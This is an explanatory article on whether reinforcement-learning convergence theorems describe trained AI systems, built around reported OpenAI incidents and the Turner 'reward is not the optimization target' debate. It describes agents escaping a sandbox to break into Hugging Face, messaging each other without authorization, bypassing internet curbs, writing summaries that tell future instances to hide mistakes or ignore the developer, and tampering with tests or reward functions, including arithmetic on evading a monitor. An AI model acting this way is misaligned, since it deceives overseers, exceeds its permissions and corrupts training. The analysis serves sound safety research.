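OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning from past training and found that cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Most of the cheating was fairly mundane, such as finding answers on public websites. Attempts to probe or exploit the surrounding computer systems also increased during one of those runs. OpenAI found that such attempts had earned positive rewards, which makes reinforcement a likely explanation for the increase. This doesn't prove that rewards caused it, since a more capable model might find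 more shortcuts anyway.

These cases weaken the sampled-behavior argument's premise that extreme strategies start with a very low probability. Breaking into a test system to copy the answer, which might have seemed extreme enough to ignore, was common enough for training to sample and reinforce. The cases don't refute the finite-run claim, because they don't establish how rare the strategies were at the start.

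Faulty tasks seem to have made this easier. Probing was especially common when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or broken. If every honest attempt fails, a method like GRPO gives a successful shortcut a very large advantage. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

At least one unwanted behavior may have started without being directly rewarded. OpenAI trains some models to work together through a dedicated tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to exchange messages during training. OpenAI believes that this began as generalization from authorized teamwork and that training then reinforced it. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents,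 rose sharply, a pattern that shared parameters can produce.

The formula $(1-p)^N$ assumes independent samples, so communication between agents also undermines it. Once one agent leaves a discovery where others can read it, they can use it without a policy update. A strategy that only one agent in ten million would find can then spread to many others within the same run. OpenAI has warned that such messages can undermine the assumption that training examples are independent, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* from Mediafax.

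OpenAI presents these hacks as unintended results of training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic, instead fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking before training it with reinforcement learning on the company's real coding tasks. Their experiment shows what can happen once a model knows the hacks, but it is weaker evidence about whether training would have found them unaided. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* omits the fine-tuning on documents. Its model still learned some hacks suited to particular tasks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not develop the broader misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found.

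### Sampled, reinforced or first seen later

A transcript from training shows that the policy sampled a behavior. To show that training also reinforced the behavior, a developer needs evidence that it earned more reward than the alternatives and that its probability rose as a result. A transcript from an evaluation or from ordinary use shows that the model can produce the behavior, but not that the policy ever sampled it during training.

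Public accounts often blur the difference between training and evaluation. After OpenAI published a timeline of the Hugging Face incident, the programmer Willison (2026) wondered whether "training run" meant an evaluation run. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* says agents' unexpected activity on government websites occurred "during training and evaluation".

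The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. Agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to their test tasks. The research organization METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

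Training had sampled and reinforced related behavior, including unauthorized communication and attempts to exploit computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that this "may have contributed" to the July incident. The incident is therefore evidence that reinforced habits can carry over to new situations, not that training had rewarded an attack on another company.

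Impossible tasks probably mattered here too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had an answer that the grader would accept, but they kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it.

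During training on September 20, 2026, an agent got around restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that its reward signal already penalized this behavior. If so, training sampled the behavior but didn't reinforce it. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its advanced models in offline environments on October 1.

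The September incident shows why the sampled-behavior argument is only partly reassuring. The argument concerns what training teaches, but a sampled action can have effects before any update. The agent had already reached an outside service, and OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If a single attempt could do serious damage, penalizing it afterward would not prevent that damage.

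OpenAI has also disclosed six other incidents, mostly from development and testing (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). In one, GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries of its own work included instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior. According to Mediafax, such instructions appeared in 2.15 percent of the monitored summaries from that model's training, compared with 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. At the higher rate, 512 summaries would contain about 11 examples, so the behavior was common enough for training to sample it repeatedly.

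In 27 summaries, another model added instructions unrelated to its task, including one to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI called this extremely rare and saw no obvious reward advantage to explain it.

| Behavior | Where it appeared | Did training reinforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a hidden program | Training | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Unauthorized messages between agents | Training, then evaluation | Yes, according to OpenAI |
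| Break-in at Hugging Face | Evaluation | It reinforced related behavior |
| Questions to an outside chatbot | Training | No, according to OpenAI |
| Instructions to hide mistakes | Training | Unknown |
| Instructions to ignore the developer | Development | No obvious reward advantage |

Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* mentions an agent called ROME that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. This shows that the behavior was sampled, but not that it was reinforced. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a harmless case of reinforcement, which OpenAI traced to a reward tied to a "Nerdy" personality, according to Improve the News' *ChatGPT's Goblin Glitch Traced to AI Training Glitch*.

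### Strategies that nobody has reported

The evidence that OpenAI's training reinforced these behaviors comes from OpenAI's own analysis. METR and Redwood Research (2026) independently investigated the July incident, but not the earlier incidents in training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Three of their staff worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They depended on OpenAI for transcripts, and it supplied a fuller set after they noted that the earlier set was incomplete.

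Developers also choose what to disclose. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. A day earlier, outside researchers had described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its six later reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often such behavior occurs.

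A developer can report only what it has noticed, even if it discloses everything it knows. OpenAI found the instructions to ignore the developer on August 9, about three weeks after they appeared. It also used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to improve its search of past runs, so the search was probably best at finding similar behavior.

Suppose a monitor checks all 5.3 million responses from a run like R1-Zero's and finds no examples of a behavior. If the monitor never misses an example, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the behavior's average probability was below about one in 1.8 million. If it catches only one example in ten, the limit rises to about one in 180,000.

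*Your AIs don't do what you want* draws on more than three thousand cases of reward hacking from ordinary use, but such cases don't show which strategies training sampled, let alone which ones it missed.

Complete training logs would let researchers estimate the chance that the next response will use a new strategy. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates this chance as the share of responses whose strategy appeared exactly once. If 53 of 5.3 million responses each used a strategy that no other response used, the chance would be about one in 100,000, assuming that the policy stayed the same. But the estimate does not show whether that probability is spread over ten undiscovered strategies or ten billion, or how much reward any of them would earn.

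## Arguments over whether the theorems apply to trained AI systems

Nobody can list the strategies that a training run missed, so whether the convergence theorems apply to real systems is partly a matter of argument. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, who did a PhD on reinforcement learning theory and posts online as TurnTrout, argues that they don't. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and he argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

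Turner applies the sampled-behavior argument to motives instead of actions. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, there is no such motive for the reward to strengthen. Turner sees no reason why learning how the button works would create one.

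In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn from rewards without using a model to predict the results of actions. But his case against the convergence theorems relies on a different kind of algorithm.

### The drug on the other side of the world

Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the best return available from each state and repeatedly recalculates it from the estimates for neighboring states:

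$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, that staying at home gives a reward of 1 per step, and that a drug ten steps away gives 100 once and nothing afterwards. If all the estimates start at zero, the estimated value of home is about 6.5 after ten rounds, all of it from staying there. In the eleventh round, the estimate for home first includes the drug's reward, discounted to about 35. Staying at home forever is worth only 10, so the resulting policy is to go to the drug.

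Turner argues that the convergence theorems don't apply "even in spirit". If such a guarantee held for real learners, he says, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become an addict. But an AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself", so a capable agent won't explore that way, and it won't explore seizing its own reward either.

Value iteration calculates from a complete table of rewards and transitions, so the drug affects its estimates before the agent has taken a step. It resembles the exact gradient in this respect, and we can learn little from it about a learner that has to sample. If such a learner took each of the ten steps, and then the drug, with probability 0.01, it would complete the sequence about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. This supports Turner's conclusion for any realistic run, but only as a claim about finite runs, which doesn't contradict any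 policy gradient theorem.

The closest theorem to Turner's setting is the one for sampled bandits in *Small steps no more*. The theorem doesn't assume that the learner keeps trying the best action, because the proof derives this from the softmax and the update rule. To show that the theorem is irrelevant, a critic has to identify another condition that real training violates.

One candidate is that a bandit always returns to the same state, so no action can end the learning. In the comments on Turner's essay, Steve Byrnes gives the example of an agent that explores by dropping an anvil on its own head. This objection is serious for a single robot in the physical world, but much weaker for a language model that trains on millions of separate attempts in simulated environments, where wrecking the environment usually ends only that attempt.

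Another assumption is that the learner can't interfere with its own training. Turner imagines an agent whose past rewards came from raspberries and which now faces a maze containing a far more rewarding blueberry. If it predicts that eating the blueberry would change its goals, it can stay out of the maze. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would probably go in. With a softmax policy, avoidance can make entering the maze very unlikely but not impossible, so it delays learning without ruling it out. The theorems would not cover an agent that rewrote its own update rule, since they assume a fixed rule.

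### What a gradient can find without exploration

In the same comments, Wei Dai described how training could produce a reward optimizer. An agent receives its reward as an input, notices that its actions affect the reward, and considers whether to try to increase it. It decides not to. But an agent slightly more inclined to try would earn more reward, so Dai expected training to strengthen that inclination.

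Quintin Pope answered that policy gradient has no gradient in that direction if the agent never explores it. Matthew Gray thought the mathematics plainly gave one. The disagreement is largely about exact versus sampled gradients, since a sampled gradient can't favor the decision until the agent has made it. If the agent makes that decision once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 512 has a 40 percent chance of containing an example, and Pope's objection holds for only a few updates. If it does so once in a billion, the first example takes about two million batches on average. Oliver Sourbut added an exception: an untried action can still gain probability through generalization, as also happens in the theory of shared parameters.

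Paul Christiano, another commenter, doubted that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward. He argued that rewards are rarely perfect measures of success, so ordinary training should already contain cases where the two differ, and a policy that followed the reward would do better there. Byrnes replied that reward and success might coincide closely in early training, so an agent could come to want to do the task and later avoid situations that would change what it wants.

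In a comment, Lukas Finnveden distinguishes two cases. Small, frequent differences between reward and success would favor pursuing reward, but a reward that went wrong only when the agent seized control of it would provide much less training signal. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a difference that occurs in one response per 1,000 would appear about 5,300 times, while one that occurs once in a billion would probably never appear. Christiano's argument therefore works well for flawed tests but poorly for a takeover of the reward system, unless learning to exploit the tests makes a takeover more likely.

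### Thoughts about reward that pretraining supplies

Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. In 2022, he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it was cleaning. In 2025, he added that he hadn't understood how pretraining would make thoughts about reward available from the start. Pretraining text includes discussion of rewards, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on estimates of what people would approve of, might then strengthen those thoughts.

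This change affects the third premise of the sampled-behavior argument, that extreme strategies start out very unlikely. At the start of training, a language model may be much more likely to produce a reward-seeking thought than a robot with no concept of reward would be.

In a later note, Turner separates two behaviors that people call reward hacking. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce high-scoring work, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. Reward optimization means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the program that calculates it. He says nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay wasn't about.

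As evidence that models don't pursue the signal itself, he cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a version of Claude trained on increasingly serious kinds of gaming altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is reassuring about the model's usual behavior, but at the same rate, a training run the size of R1-Zero's would contain about 1,300 attempts. Whether they became common would depend on how much reward they earned compared with the alternatives.

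Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs seek reward. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it unprompted. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal. That threshold suits a claim about a system's main motivation, but it is less useful as a safety standard because a model that tampered with its reward in 5 percent of tasks would not disprove his prediction.

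### A trained network that follows reward by itself

On the discussion site LessWrong, a user called Noosphere89 posted the question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The user asked for known results, ideally proofs, on which algorithms optimize reward, and preferred answers that either gave finite-time results or defended the infinite limit as a reasonable approximation to real training.

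The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the claim fails even when restricted to model-free algorithms, because such an algorithm can train a network that itself learns to pursue reward. His example is a two-armed bandit in which the better arm sometimes changes. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose the left arm. If the right arm then becomes the better one, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes this.

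A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, can do better if it also receives its past rewards as input. After the same algorithm trains it on many swaps, it chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times and then changes to the other. Its weights are frozen at this point, so the change involves no policy gradient update.

Waiting for several failures before changing arms can be the best strategy. Suppose that the better arm succeeds 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and that there is a 1 percent chance before each choice that these rates swap. After a long run of successes on one arm, the probability that the other is now better is about 2 percent. Five failures in a row raise it to 5, 11, 24, 42 and 63 percent, so changing arms is justified only after the fifth. An ideal policy makes this inference within a single episode, even if the algorithm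 that trained it only strengthens rewarded choices.

Branwen's example is a good argument against inferring a trained network's behavior from the simplicity of its training algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the network values reward in Turner's sense, because the bandit has no task apart from collecting reward, so the network never has to choose between the two. Branwen also points out that a simple rule based on recent rewards could replace the network once it has solved the problem. A system that changes arms after five failures might therefore be predicting reward or only counting failures.

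The example doesn't follow from the tabular theorems either. The best choice depends on the whole history of choices and rewards, and 20 steps allow about a trillion histories. A tabular policy would need separate logits for each history. The recurrent network uses far fewer parameters because it shares them across histories, so the theorems' guarantee no longer applies. Branwen accepts that there is no general rule, and that the outcome depends on the environment, the amount of data and computation, and how far training has converged.

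Seth Herd gave a different answer, based on agents that choose actions by predicting future reward. He expects a sufficiently capable agent of this kind to optimize for reward, and thinks that humans do the same, though badly. Another participant cited AlphaZero, which searches for moves with high predicted and simulated reward. These systems use reward to choose actions, whereas a policy gradient algorithm uses it only to change the policy. Herd acknowledged that his answer rested on theory rather than the empirical results Noosphere89 had asked for.

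Neither Branwen nor Herd supplied a convergence rate or defended the infinite limit. Finite-time theorems exist, such as those for exact natural policy gradient and for softmax-linear policies with resets, but they only bound how much reward a policy earns and don't establish whether it earns that reward by pursuing it. The lower bounds for plain policy gradient show that the infinite limit can be a very poor approximation of finite training.

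### What optimal behavior leaves open

Even if a training run reached an optimal policy, it wouldn't follow that the system values reward. In Turner's example, an agent is rewarded in training only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object. An agent that pursues reward, one that pursues the goal and one that pursues red objects would all behave identically and earn the maximum reward. A convergence theorem applies equally to all three because it concerns only the probabilities of actions. The agents would behave differently in a new environment with a red object away from the goal, but the theorem doesn't cover that environment.

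Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a similar ambiguity between systems that seek whatever training selects for and schemers, which seek it only as a means to some long-term goal. Redwood suggests that training might favor the first kind, because a schemer needs extra reasoning that training never uses and that might therefore fade. This argument concerns how networks develop, and evidence about it would have to come from inside the network or from its behavior in new situations.

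However, Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices and doesn't require it to represent reward internally. If training includes tasks where a model can get more reward by leaving the work undone, an optimal policy leaves it undone. Convergence would then produce the behavior Turner describes, at least on the training distribution. Whether the same policy would choose reward over the task outside that distribution depends on how it generalizes.

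An optimal policy also need not be extreme. In the earlier coding example, tampering with the tests is optimal if it earns the reward of 1 more reliably than an honest solution, say 99 percent of the time instead of 90. But if a monitor catches 5 percent of tampering attempts and gives them a reward of −1, the average reward for tampering falls to about 0.89, below the honest solution's 0.90, so the honest solution is optimal. If the model can also tamper in a way that the monitor never catches, that becomes the best action, with an average reward of 0.99. The theorems could therefore support a safety argument, but only if developers had ruled out every form of tampering that earns more reward than an honest solution.

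The size of the reward can matter little. Suppose a model overwrites its reward program to return two billion instead of 1. Under GRPO, if the 15 other responses in the group earn 1 each, the tampering response gets the same advantage as a single correct response among 15 failures. If the system caps rewards at 1, tampering earns no more than an honest solution that always works.

Noosphere89 considered the debate important because a system that optimizes reward would need a much more secure reward function. Turner concludes instead that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and focus on the reasoning that training builds. But a flaw in the reward can cause trouble whether or not the system optimizes reward, because training can reinforce an exploit once the policy samples it.

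### Whether stopping early is a choice

Turner treats limited exploration as a property of real agents, while some respondents see it as something developers are trying to fix. Daniel Filan points out in the comments on Turner's essay that if a training algorithm didn't find high-reward policies, developers would look for one that did. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* similarly argues that the researchers who design these algorithms are themselves pursuing higher reward, along with efficiency and generality.

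Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment that illustrates the difference. An agent in a grid learns a simple task near its starting point, and a distant set of buttons determines its reward. The reward normally matches its performance on the task, but the agent could reach the buttons and change their settings. If random changes to the buttons usually led to very bad rewards, Steiner expected a simple gradient-trained agent to learn the task and never learn to use the buttons. He expected an agent designed for difficult exploration to find them and learn how they worked. Turner said he would make broadly similar predictions. If these predictions are right, the simple agent's good behavior depends on an algorithm that developers have other reasons to replace.

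The argument for treating early stopping as a fact about algorithms is based on the cost of longer training. Even if a one-in-a-trillion behavior didn't become less likely during training, a run like R1-Zero's would need about 130,000 times as many responses to have an even chance of sampling it. Developers also have little reason to keep paying for training once the reward curve is flat, so nobody has to make them stop.

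But developers can change nearly every term in that calculation. They can switch to an update rule that promotes rare actions faster, reset the reference policy, add worked solutions from another model, or give partial credit for the early steps of a long strategy. They can have reason to do this without wanting the dangerous behavior, because the same changes help with difficult mathematics. They can also save a finished model and resume training it later with a larger budget.

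What seemed in 2024 to be a technical limit on how long language models could be trained with reinforcement learning has already moved. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that RLHF couldn't run for too long because the model soon learned to game the network that scored its answers, and that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model in an open domain. DeepSeek avoided part of the problem by using fixed rules to check R1-Zero's answers. This removed one reason for stopping early on tasks with checkable answers, but it didn't solve the harder problem of rewarding open-ended work.

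Karpathy's example also shows a weakness in relying on developers to stop training. The developers ended RLHF runs early because the answers visibly got worse. If a strategy exploited flaws in their own evaluations as well as in the reward, they would see no such decline, and rising scores would encourage them to continue.
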